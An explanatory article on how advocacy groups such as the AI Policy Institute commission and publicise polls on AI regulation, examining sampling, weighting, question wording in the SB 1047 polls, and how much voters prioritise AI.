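# Commissioning opinion polls to win support for AI regulation

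## Who commissions polls on AI regulation, and how are they meant to work?

A commissioned poll is a survey paid for by an organisation with a stake in the result, whoever does the interviewing. Companies, unions and charities in the United States have long used such polls to persuade legislators that voters are on their side. Since 2023 advocacy groups have done the same for laws on AI. They pay for a survey, find that most voters want AI regulated, and take the figures to reporters and Congress.

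The best-known of these groups is the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that the entrepreneur Daniel Colson founded in 2023. AIPI launched on 9 August 2023 with a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, which reported a YouGov online poll of 1,001 registered voters from July. Among those voters, 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% mainly excited, while 72% preferred to slow its development down and 8% to speed it up. Similar shares of Democrats (75%) and Republicans (78%) thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. AIPI reported support for a federal agency to regulate AI only as a ratio, "more than 3:1" in favour. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* gave the percentages, 56% to 14%.

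Later accounts of this poll, including AIPI's own, disagree on some figures. As late as November 2026, AIPI's home page gave the share who favored slowing AI down as 82%, and TIME printed the same number in July 2024. The launch release has 72%, as do two outside reports, The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, so 72% is the safer figure. In the release, 82% is the share who did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, so someone may have copied the wrong line. The release also gives two figures for the share who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% in the headline and 86% in the text. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but the tables are the better source for anyone citing an AIPI number.

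AIPI also set out its strategy in the launch release. It wrote that "policymakers are political actors" and that the field had no organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion". Its reasoning was roughly that most voters want AI slowed and regulated, so politicians have an incentive to vote that way, but many of them do not know it. Regular polling would show them, and would also establish AIPI as an expert body whose calls lawmakers return. AIPI could then recommend legislation and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It was open about wanting legislation focused on catastrophe and human extinction, although much of the public debate was about jobs.

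AIPI acknowledged a weakness in this plan in the same document, saying that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics" because the technology had so far had only moderate effects. *Support* is the share of respondents who favour a policy when asked about it. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to voters relative to other issues, especially when they choose whom to vote for. A legislator may lose nothing by voting against a policy that has 80% support but almost no salience. AIPI's polls mostly measure support, but the incentive its strategy relies on also depends on salience.

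Colson still runs AIPI, which measures public opinion on AI, and according to its website he is also founder and executive director of the AI Policy Network, a separate "advocacy and lobbying non-profit" that AIPI calls its sister organisation. This arrangement is common in Washington because American tax law restricts lobbying by charities but leaves "social welfare" organisations much freer to do it. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists the Network as a social welfare organisation. Skyline, an outside firm, registered in April 2025 to lobby for the Network on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", and its lobbyists included Chris Stewart, a congressman until 2023.

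AIPI gets at least some of its money from donors who worry about the same risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of a few wealthy donors, lists three grants to AIPI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype: $142,000 and $300,000 in 2024, and $1,635,000 in 2025. It lists none for 2026.

### Other sponsors

Groups with different concerns commission these polls, and each tends to ask about the harm it already works on. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,022 voters about preemption, a federal bar on state AI laws. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* presented the issue as one of protecting children online. Common Sense Media published the poll in the same month that it led 77 organisations in lobbying congressional leaders against the bar. The Institute for Family Studies, a think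 tank concerned with marriage and family life, began in 2024 by asking 2,000 adults under 40 about AI romance. It then polled voters on preemption three times in 2025, as it recounts in *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026). The institute has also received Tallinn's money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lists a $295,000 grant for general support in 2026.

Sponsors also use one another's polls. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, hosts AIPI's *SB1047 California Poll* crosstabs (2024) on its website. The poll concerned a California bill on safety testing and liability for large AI models.

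Polls can also serve opponents of AI regulation. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, published its quarterly survey of attitudes to free expression alongside a warning from its legislative counsel, John Coleman, that AI laws must not stop Americans "from criticizing those in power". The AI industry has put its publicly announced money into other kinds of campaigning. Leading the Future, a pro-industry political committee, had raised $100 million by October 2025, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), and its offshoot Build American AI planned advertisements for a single federal policy instead of differing state ones. Companies can also commission polls and keep the results private, so the published polls probably understate how much polling the industry does.

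### Making the poll

The sponsor first decides what to ask about, and AIPI tends to follow the legislative calendar. Its June 2026 survey, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), included questions on a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, an executive order then under discussion at the White House, and whether Congress should make the government's AI testing office permanent by law. AIPI's *AI Toplines*, the published questionnaire with its results, shows the usual form. Respondents read a short description of the proposal, then a sentence or two each on what supporters and opponents say, and answer support, oppose or not sure. Other questions are forced choices between two stated positions.

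Choosing which options to offer is a large part of designing a poll. Colson told TIME in 2024 that voters found both halting AI development and giving industry a free hand unattractive, and that they overwhelmingly want a third path, development with guardrails, "when we present that in the polling". This may well be a fair account of public opinion, but AIPI chose the options that respondents were given.

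The next step is to find a sample. In 2023 AIPI hired YouGov to conduct the survey; in June 2026 it wrote and ran the questionnaire itself and bought respondents through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take online surveys. Opt-in panels are fast, and AIPI had its 1,007 likely voters within two days. The slower method starts from a random draw. AP-NORC's *January 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a panel for which the research organisation NORC drew households from a list covering about 97% of those in America, then contacted them by post, email, telephone and home visits. People in such a panel did not volunteer for it, although those who decline can still skew it.

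AIPI defends its panels by citing a check from 2023, when it paid YouGov to put a set of AIPI's questions, word for word, to the same target population. AIPI reports that the results "tracked closely", which is some reassurance about the supplier. But YouGov's respondents are also volunteers, so a bias common to online volunteers would show up in both surveys. And because both surveys used the same wording, the check could not show how the wording affected the answers.

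Then the pollster weights the answers. Suppose women make up 60% of respondents but 52% of voters. Each woman then counts as 0.87 of a person and each man as 1.2, so that women make up 52% of the weighted sample. AIPI weights by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gives less weight to respondents who failed questions designed to catch people clicking at random.

### What the margin of error covers

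Weighting makes a sample more representative and less precise, and the reported margin of error shows by how much. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at 95% confidence is at most

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

which for 1,007 people comes to 3.1 percentage points. AIPI reported 4.2 for its June 2026 survey. Running the formula backwards, a margin of 4.2 points is what a simple random sample of about 544 people would give. Weighting, in other words, cost the survey nearly half its effective size. The reason is that a few heavily weighted respondents can move the total a good deal, and their answers are as subject to chance as anyone else's. The correction for gender in the example above would cost almost nothing (100 respondents would be worth about 97), so AIPI's raw sample must have needed much heavier adjustment than that.

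Pollsters call the ratio of actual to effective sample size the design effect. For AIPI's survey it is about 1.85, which is high but not disreputable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), which surveyed a randomly recruited panel of 1,330 adults, reports a design effect of 1.68 and a margin of error of 3.5 points. AIPI deserves some credit for reporting the larger margin of error that accounts for the design effect, since many sponsors report only the margin for a simple random sample.

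The margin of error hardly matters for the main results. When 78% of respondents choose mandatory safety standards and 8% choose no regulation, a four-point error in either figure doesn't change which option leads. The margin matters more for subgroups. AIPI's June sample contained about 339 Republicans, and if weighting reduced precision for them as much as it did for the full sample, their figures have a margin of roughly 7 points. Gaps of two to six points between the parties, which AIPI describes as negligible, are therefore too small for the survey to measure well.

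The margin of error leaves out the larger uncertainties. Its formula assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel is not. If people who join survey panels feel differently about AI from other voters, for reasons other than age, sex, race, education or past vote, weighting will not remove the difference and the margin will not reflect it. The margin also leaves out the effect of the questions themselves. Fox News tells readers of its own AI poll that question wording and order can influence results "in addition to sampling error", and this caution is more important when the poll's sponsor wants a particular answer.

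### Releasing it

Sponsors publish toplines, which give the overall result for each question and usually its wording, and crosstabs, which break those results down by group. AIPI publishes both. The crosstabs can be long, and those for its January 2026 survey of House districts run to 149 pages. Few reporters will read that much, but publishing the tables lets sceptics check the wording and is the main reason outsiders can assess AIPI's polls.

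A sponsor can spread one survey's results over several announcements. AIPI held back part of its July 2023 results and released them two days after the first batch, in *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*.

Another technique is to offer the results exclusively to one outlet. The outlet gets its own story, and the sponsor gets a full article where it might otherwise have got a paragraph. In July 2024 TIME ran an AIPI poll of 1,040 Americans "shared exclusively" with the magazine. The poll was about competition with China, then the industry's favourite argument against regulation. It found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that AIPI advocates "a more cautious path", gave the sample size and margin of error, and quoted Colson at some length, but the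 article included no comment on the poll from the other side of the argument. In September 2026 Semafor ran an exclusive on another AI poll (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*), in which half of the voters surveyed thought AI was moving too fast.

Poll results tend to lose detail as they are repeated. In one of AIPI's June 2026 questions, 68% of likely voters preferred a formal safety review for advanced models to light-touch oversight. By the end of the month, *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026), from the Colorado radio station NewsTalk 600 KCOL, reported that "68% of Americans support a formal review process". It replaced likely voters with Americans and presented a preference between two options as simple support for one. The distortion is small here, since 65% also backed a formal review when AIPI asked about it alone.

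### Aiming at particular legislators

A national majority means little to a member of Congress, who is elected by one state or district, so sponsors poll in competitive states and districts. In January 2026 AIPI surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts, and in February it surveyed 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races, including Georgia, Maine and Michigan. In both surveys 81% preferred regulatory guardrails, while 8% in the House districts and 6% in the Senate states preferred no regulation. The only quotation in the release, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, is from Mark Beall, who directs work with Congress and the executive branch at the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group. He said the results showed that "we need AI legislation now".

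These surveys are better evidence about battlegrounds in general than about any one of them. AIPI's *Generic Crosstabs* (2026) for the House survey show 248 to 300 respondents in each district. The margin of error is 2.4 points for the pooled sample but would be 7 or 8 for a single district, assuming the same loss of precision from weighting. The Michigan district's sample was 65% women, which suggests that AIPI balanced the ten districts as a group rather than individually. A lobbyist could safely tell a member from Michigan that voters in seats like his want guardrails, but an exact percentage for his own district would be much less reliable. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), a survey of many policies including AI, had 400 to 592 respondents in each of 28 districts, which makes it a sounder basis for claims about individual districts.

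The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, polled the constituents of two legislators who were behind a bill to block state laws on the development of AI models: Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Public Policy Polling surveyed 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district for the group on 14 and 15 May 2026. The group announced the results a week later under the title *Obernolte's Constituents Oppose Congressman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). It announced the results of the Trahan poll on 1 June in *Trahan's Constituents Oppose Congresswoman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), and put out a joint release against both legislators on 4 June. The 3.3-point margin of error it gave for the Obernolte poll assumes a simple random sample of 866 people and doesn't account for weighting.

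The group also tried to measure how the issue would affect votes. In Obernolte's district, 56% opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 43% said they would be less likely to back a candidate who supported doing so. For a candidate who supported weaker rules on chatbots, the latter figure was 53%, and for one who supported faster approval of data centres without local input, it was 56%. People are poor judges of what will sway their own vote, so these figures are best used to compare the issues, and catastrophic risk had the smallest stated effect of the three.

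The press release left out how voters felt about Obernolte himself. *PPP Obernolte Poll May 2026* (2026), the published questionnaire, shows that 42% had a favourable opinion of him, 29% had an unfavourable one and 29% were unsure. Immediately after asking for that opinion, the pollster described his bill to respondents as one that would "weaken or water down existing California laws" protecting people from AI's most dangerous harms, including biological and chemical weapons. 56% of respondents opposed the bill as described.

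## How much does the answer depend on the wording?

Few voters have an opinion about a particular AI bill before a pollster describes it to them, so the description supplies much of what they know about it. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that polled Americans about AI that April, warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions" instead of meaningful attitudes. The description can move the result a long way. Within three months, pollsters in California reported both 77% and 28% support for SB 1047, the state's 2024 bill on AI safety testing and liability.

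### Five polls on one bill

The 77% comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, commissioned the survey. The interviewers said that companies would have to test their most powerful systems, add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could be used to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, and answer to the state's attorney general if they did neither. The interviewers gave no argument against the bill.

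AIPI's July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), presented both sides of the debate, and AIPI polled again in August for its release *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*. A few days later the polling firm Bold Decision got the opposite result, which Rosenblatt, one of its partners, reported in the memo *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). In September AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was then at the Mercatus Center, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

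| Dates, 2024 | Poll | California sample | Arguments in the question | Support / oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research | 800 likely voters | For only | 77% / not given | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 voters | Both; opponents allege "fear mongering" | 59% / 20% | 75% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 voters | Not in the release | 65% / 25% | 72% |
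| 9–12 August | Bold Decision | 1,005 likely voters | Against only | 28% / 46% | 38% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI and Ball | 1,018 likely voters | Both, agreed with a critic | 62% / 25% | 71% |

The last column divides support by support plus opposition, leaving out people who were neutral or unsure. On that measure, AIPI's polls barely differ from one another, and only Bold Decision's poll differs much from the rest. Support in AIPI's polls appeared to rise from 59% to 65% between July and August, but opposition also rose and fewer people were unsure.

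The California Chamber of Commerce promoted Bold Decision's poll just before the bill's final votes and got it into Politico's California newsletter. The Chamber also defended the poll's wording when the journalist Garrison Lovely asked about it for The American Prospect. The Chamber is therefore the most likely funder, though neither Bold Decision's memo nor Lovely's article says who paid.

Just before the question, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. In the question itself, they read that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and expose small startups to fines that could reach "tens of millions of dollars" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". They also read that some people said the bill would drive investment and jobs out of the state. They were then asked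 for their view "given everything you just read".

The Chamber told Lovely that the question drew directly on the bill, and pointed to the passages on financial penalties. The bill did include penalties, but a small startup was among the companies least likely to face them. Lovely reported that the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any model then known. The attorney general could sue if a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety and the developer had also ignored its own safety plan or fallen short of industry best practice. Lovely did not describe disobeying an official as grounds for a suit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024), a round-up by a supporter of the bill, quotes an AI founder, Aidan McLau, who says of spending $100 million on training that "no startup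 does".

The claim about an agency had more basis in fact. AIPI's own July survey described a new Frontier Model Division that would oversee compliance, although that is a narrower job than deciding how companies may develop models. The division was also the least popular of the eight provisions AIPI tested, with 53% support, compared with 74% for requiring safety measures on advanced models. A pollster can therefore shift the result by choosing which part of a bill to describe, without saying anything false.

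Bold Decision's memo also reports that voters "express great concern" that bills like SB 1047 may hamper innovation and cost jobs. None of the five questions printed in the memo measures that concern, which the pollster had suggested to respondents.

AIPI's July question was much fairer, but not neutral. AIPI told respondents that supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents worried about red tape, companies leaving the state and harm to small and open-source developers. It added that opponents said supporters "are fear mongering", which makes the opponents sound dismissive, and it repeated the charge in August. The charge probably didn't matter much, because 62% were still in favour in September, when the questionnaire dropped it and gave opponents a more serious argument about open-source AI and the concentration of power.

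Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the wording of Bold Decision's poll for the Chamber "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". Teri Olle, of the co-sponsor Economic Security California, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that AIPI's question was at least an attempt at balance. Strictly, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey, and its organisers have no interest in the answers. Bold Decision counted its answers, so it is fairer to accuse it of asking a *leading question*, one whose wording pushes respondents towards one answer. Even with that wording, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill.

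### What happened when a critic helped write the questions

AIPI says it worked with Ball after criticism of earlier polling on the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account sympathetic to the bill's supporters, calls the exercise an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on a test that both will accept. Such a collaboration removes the easiest objection to a commissioned poll, that the sponsor wrote the questions to suit itself.

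The opening question described the bill and gave an argument from each side. Support led by 37 points, 62% to 25%. The pollsters then presented fuller arguments, in which opponents said that the law should deal with current harms and leave long-term risks to the federal government. The lead was now 26 points, with 54% agreeing more with supporters and 28% with opponents. Finally, the pollsters named people and organizations on each side. Supporters included Elon Musk, the Los Angeles Times, a large union and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. The lead fell to 15 points, 48% to 33%.

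Democrats account for most of the fall. At the start, 68% of them supported the bill, but only 50% sided with its supporters once they saw the names, while Republicans went from 53% to 47%. A plausible reason is that two prominent Democrats were listed among the critics and Musk among the supporters. The comparison is imperfect because supporting a bill and agreeing more with its supporters are different questions, and respondents saw the names and arguments together. But voters in a real campaign hear from both sides and know who is on each, so the 15-point lead may be the better guide to how the bill would have fared in a campaign.

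AIPI's July survey had already shown signs that support was soft. Its release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, quoted Colson on a "decisive public mandate". But 47% of respondents wanted their representatives to vote for the bill, 15% wanted them to vote against it, and 38% were unsure.

A pollster can hide that uncertainty by leaving out a "not sure" option. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid YouGov to survey 1,136 registered voters nationwide in September 2024. Its announcement, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), led with the share who wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign. The group's questionnaire, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), offered only two answers, "sign it" and "reject it". AIPI had asked Californians a similar question in July with a "not sure" option, and found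 52% for signing, 14% for a veto and 34% unsure. Among those with an opinion, 79% wanted him to sign. The two polls covered different populations, but a sponsor could have reported much the same opinion as either 52% or 80% support.

The YouGov poll also reused the May survey's description of the bill almost word for word, again with no opposing argument. Support was 78%, one point away from the May figure, even though the pollster, month and population had all changed. Because one-sided wording gives very repeatable results, a similar result in a second poll doesn't by itself confirm the first.

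### Agreeing, choosing and supporting

AIPI's June 2026 survey used several question formats. The highest figures came from asking whether people agreed with a statement: 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them. When people had to choose between an oversight policy and a lighter alternative, between 62% and 78% chose oversight. When AIPI described a single proposal for testing or review, with arguments on each side, support ranged from 59% to 71%. Shared safety standards with other countries, which AIPI left out of its comparison, had less support, with 55% in favor and 26% opposed.

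One possible reason for the high agreement is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Agreeing is polite, and it takes less thought than finding an objection. Researchers can measure it by putting a statement to a random half of the sample and its opposite to the other half. Suppose 80% of one half agree that the government should regulate AI more, and 35% of the other half agree that it should regulate AI less. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people would have agreed with both statements, and at most 65% would have agreed only with the first. AIPI's three statements all favour control and none has a reversed version, so the effect of acquiescence on the 82–86% agreement is unknown.

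The statements also leave out anything a voter might dislike. An off switch seems to have no drawbacks, and AIPI's question gave no details of who would build it or what it would do. The statement about Congress combines the claim that there is "a serious risk" with the claim that someone should deal with it, so anyone who doubts the risk has to reject both.

Questions in different formats also asked about different proposals, so the gap between formats can't be attributed to format alone. Within a single format, 59% supported having government experts test advanced models before release, while 71% supported making companies run safety tests themselves. That 12-point gap is about as large as the differences between formats. AIPI came closest to holding the proposal constant when it asked about a formal safety review, and there support for oversight was only three points higher in the forced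 choice than in the single-proposal question. So the format may not matter much once a question includes some opposing case.

The gap is wider among young voters. In AIPI's *Crosstabs* (2026), 74% of people aged 18 to 34 agreed with an off switch, but only 44% supported a formal safety review, and 35% opposed it. With 215 people in this group, the margin of error is around 9 points, but a 30-point difference is too large for chance to explain. Their agreement with a principle was a poor guide to their support for a concrete policy.

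AIPI argues that support holds up when the questions are reworded. In its report, it compares eight questions on federal oversight, and the pro-oversight answer leads by at least five to two on all of them. AIPI also says it tested several subjects "using split-sample experiments". In a *split-ballot experiment*, random parts of one sample get different wordings of the same question, so a difference in the answers must come from the wording or from chance. However, the crosstabs show between 1,005 and 1,007 respondents for each of the eight questions. Practically everyone answered all of them, one after another, and a person who has just endorsed safety testing may want to stay consistent. The eight results are still some evidence for AIPI's claim, but most of the questions concern different policies rather than different wordings of the same one.

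### A real split ballot

YouGov tested the effect of wording in an experiment in April 2023, after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause on some AI development. Its first poll, of 20,810 adults, mentioned those leaders and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" but gave no opposing view, and 69% favoured a pause (YouGov, 2023). It then randomly divided a new sample into three groups. Support was 58% when the question gave no background, 61% with the leaders' warning, and 60% with the warning and a statement of opposition. YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference, at least among the versions it tried.

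The leaders' warning got 69% in the first poll and 61% about two weeks later in the second, with the same wording. That 8-point gap is larger than the gap between three different wordings within one poll. Timing, sampling and earlier questions can all affect a result, but anyone comparing separate polls will tend to attribute the whole difference to wording.

That caution applies to a third result on the pause. Rethink Priorities worded its question more neutrally, telling respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and others disagreed, and found 51% support and 25% opposition. It suggested that the neutral framing might explain the lower figure. But it also recruited from a different panel and offered a neutral option, which 20% of respondents chose. Some of them would presumably have leaned towards a pause if pressed.

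Together with the polls on SB 1047, the YouGov experiment suggests that wording matters most when it changes the policy being described. YouGov varied what it told respondents about who wanted a pause and why, but kept the pause itself the same, and the answers moved by three points. Bold Decision's wording changed the policy itself, and a person could consistently oppose fining small startups on the orders of bureaucrats while supporting safety tests for the largest developers.

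### Message testing

Some surveys use loaded wording on purpose. Campaigns test messages by showing people an argument and measuring whether it changes their views, which is legitimate research into persuasion. But the results are misleading if the sponsor presents them as what people thought before seeing the argument.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, made that accusation in March 2026 against Blue Rose Research, whose survey on AI and the cost of living tested messages for Democrats. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* objects to a question that made respondents choose between helping American workers, at some cost to technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives even if they eliminated jobs. Respondents who thought new technology could raise both profits and wages had no answer to pick. ITIF also quotes a statement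 about an economy "already rigged for the elite", which 64% of respondents agreed with. It found that Blue Rose had also tested an advertisement saying AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a projection ITIF says has no credible basis.

Most of this criticism is fair, and the last slide of Blue Rose's report, as ITIF describes it, is about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". But ITIF overreaches in saying that the choice about workers shows nothing about what people want. It shows which side they take when they have to choose, and politicians sometimes have to make that choice. ITIF also complains that the report emphasized the 69% who expected superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful over a near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. Those answers are compatible, since a person can be hopeful about AI in general and afraid of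 a superintelligent version.

AIPI's best-known result, a 78% to 8% win for mandatory guardrails, has a milder form of the same fault. AIPI writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". In this question, though, the guardrails option mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, but no costs. The alternative is no regulation of AI systems at all, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity, and the question gives no reason to prefer it. Oversight won by less against more realistic alternatives. It beat voluntary testing by 65% to 22%, and standards that companies set for themselves by 62% to 24%.

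### Which findings survive

The direction of opinion on safety testing and review holds up well across different wordings. In the polls that described the policy reasonably accurately and presented the opposing case, supporters always outnumbered opponents, usually by about two to one or more. The lead was smaller, 48% to 33%, when AIPI and Ball told respondents who was on each side. Sponsors without AIPI's agenda have found majorities too. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question three months later and found 70% in favour and 21% against. Carnegie California (2025), which surveyed 1,601 adults in the state through YouGov, reported that Californians want government to require safety tests of the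 most advanced systems, with industry helping to write the guidelines.

The size of the majority is much less certain. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked nearly identical questions and got results 15 points apart, so whether a poll finds 60% or 70% support shouldn't count for much. AIPI concedes part of this in its online summary of the June survey: "The size of the oversight majority depends on the question."

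Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026, 63% of AIPI's respondents chose to outlaw AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, when the other option was no regulation. When the other option was guardrails, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the guardrails. AIPI correctly interprets this as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for prohibition. Support for keeping out local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38% when guardrails were an option. An advocate who quoted only the 63% or the 57% would give a misleading picture of public opinion.

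Polls on whether states should regulate AI at all can seem to conflict because their questions describe different situations. Many voters evidently prefer one national law, but few of them want states to wait for it. Bold Decision found that Californians preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%, a result the Chamber's side could cite against SB 1047. A month later, in the poll AIPI designed with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted to leave AI to the federal government alone. In AIPI's 2026 national survey, half of voters would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, another 20% would let them set their own rules, and 16% would bar them from regulating.

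## How much do voters care about AI compared with other issues?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured both in one October survey, so differences between pollsters can't explain the gap. It found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. When Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked respondents to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21% picked AI, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living, 44% for jobs and the economy, and 41% for healthcare.

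At least 45% of respondents wanted more regulation but didn't put AI in their top five. That is about two-thirds of the 66% who wanted more regulation, and it assumes that all of the 21% who picked AI wanted more regulation too. The real share is probably somewhat larger, because some of the people who picked AI may want Congress to promote it.

AI is quickly becoming a higher priority for voters, however. In December 2025 only 7% of Navigator's respondents put AI in their top five issues. The figure was 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when AI drew level with crime and taxes. No other issue that Navigator tested grew as much during the year. Support for more regulation rose only from 60% to 66% over the same period. An advocate who polled only on support would therefore have had much the same number to show legislators in October as in December, although three times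 as many people saw AI as a priority.

### Strict and loose measures

Estimates of how much voters care about AI in 2026 range from about 1% to 77%, depending on how the pollster asks. The strictest measure is an open question. Gallup telephones a random sample of adults (1,200 in July) and asks them to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list. It publishes the results monthly in a running table, *Most Important Problem* (Gallup, 2026). NBC News also asked about a single top issue in October, according to *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters for their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Fox News used the loosest measure, asking 1,002 registered voters how urgent AI regulation is without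 comparing it with other issues (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

| Source and date, 2026 | What respondents did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Named the most important problem, with no list | 1%, for "advancement of computers/technology" |
| NBC News, reported by Reason, October | Gave the most important issue | 3%, for AI data centres |
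| The Argument, reported by Jain, 29 May–3 June | Gave their two top issues | 6% |
| Navigator Research, October | Picked five priorities | 21% |
| Fox News, reported by Balara, 15–18 May | Rated the urgency of AI regulation alone | 77% (40% "extremely", 37% "very") |

Gallup has no category for AI, so the 1% is for the nearest one. From May to July, less than 0.5% of respondents gave answers in that category. Gallup may have counted some answers about AI in other categories. It might have put worries about AI taking jobs under unemployment, for example, and others under "other non-economic", which accounted for 5% of respondents in September.

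But an open question makes almost every issue look small. Healthcare got 3% in Gallup's September poll and 41% in Navigator's a few weeks later, and few politicians would conclude from Gallup's figure that healthcare doesn't affect elections. The 1% is better read as a sign that hardly anyone thinks of AI first when nobody has mentioned it. The government and poor leadership came to mind for 30%, and the cost of living for 13%.

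The Fox News result has the opposite problem. Fox and The Argument both surveyed registered voters nationwide, but Fox found 77% and The Argument found 6%. The polls were about two weeks apart, and opinion can't have changed that much in that time. A respondent who tells Fox that AI regulation is very urgent can say the same of inflation, crime and healthcare. The interviewer has also just raised the subject, and "not urgent" can sound careless about something that might be dangerous.

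When voters rate issues one at a time, they can call many of them very important. In Pew Research Center's pre-election survey, which used this method, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, and clear majorities of both parties' voters said the same of the future of democracy (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). But when people may name only two issues, AI can gain only if another issue loses. An election forces a similar choice, since a voter has one vote for a House seat and has to weigh every issue at once.

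Lists also distort the answers, because they remind people of issues they would not have thought of and because the result depends on how many issues are listed. If people picked five issues at random from a list of 20, each issue would get 25%. So the 21% who put AI in their top five could still feel fairly weakly about it, and the rise from 7% is more informative than the level.

Ratings of a single issue are still useful for comparing groups. In the Fox survey, 69% of voters under 30 called AI regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. Both groups answered the same question, so the inflation should affect them about equally.

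### How many votes are at stake

If 6% of voters name AI as one of their top two issues, then by that measure at most 6% might base their vote on it, whether 55% or 85% of the public supports regulation.

The number of voters who could switch candidates over AI is smaller still. Take a district with 100,000 voters, where 6,000 count AI as a top issue, and suppose that 80% of those 6,000 want it regulated. An incumbent who opposes regulation then disagrees with 4,800 of them and agrees with 1,200. Suppose half of the 4,800 would otherwise have voted for him, and one in five of that half switches to his opponent because of AI. He loses 480 votes. On the same assumptions, he gains 120 from his opponent. His net loss is 360 votes, and because each one also goes to his opponent, the margin moves by 720 votes, or 0.7 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close race. The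 assumptions about switching are invented, and the 6% was probably out of date by the election, given how fast Navigator's figure rose in the autumn. But even at 12%, the margin would move by less than 1.5 points.

The Argument's poll also suggests that fear of AI does little to make it a voting issue. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and that 25% of all voters thought so but didn't rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, the share who ranked it that high was about one in 18. These two rates are hard to tell apart because the figures are rounded to whole percentages.

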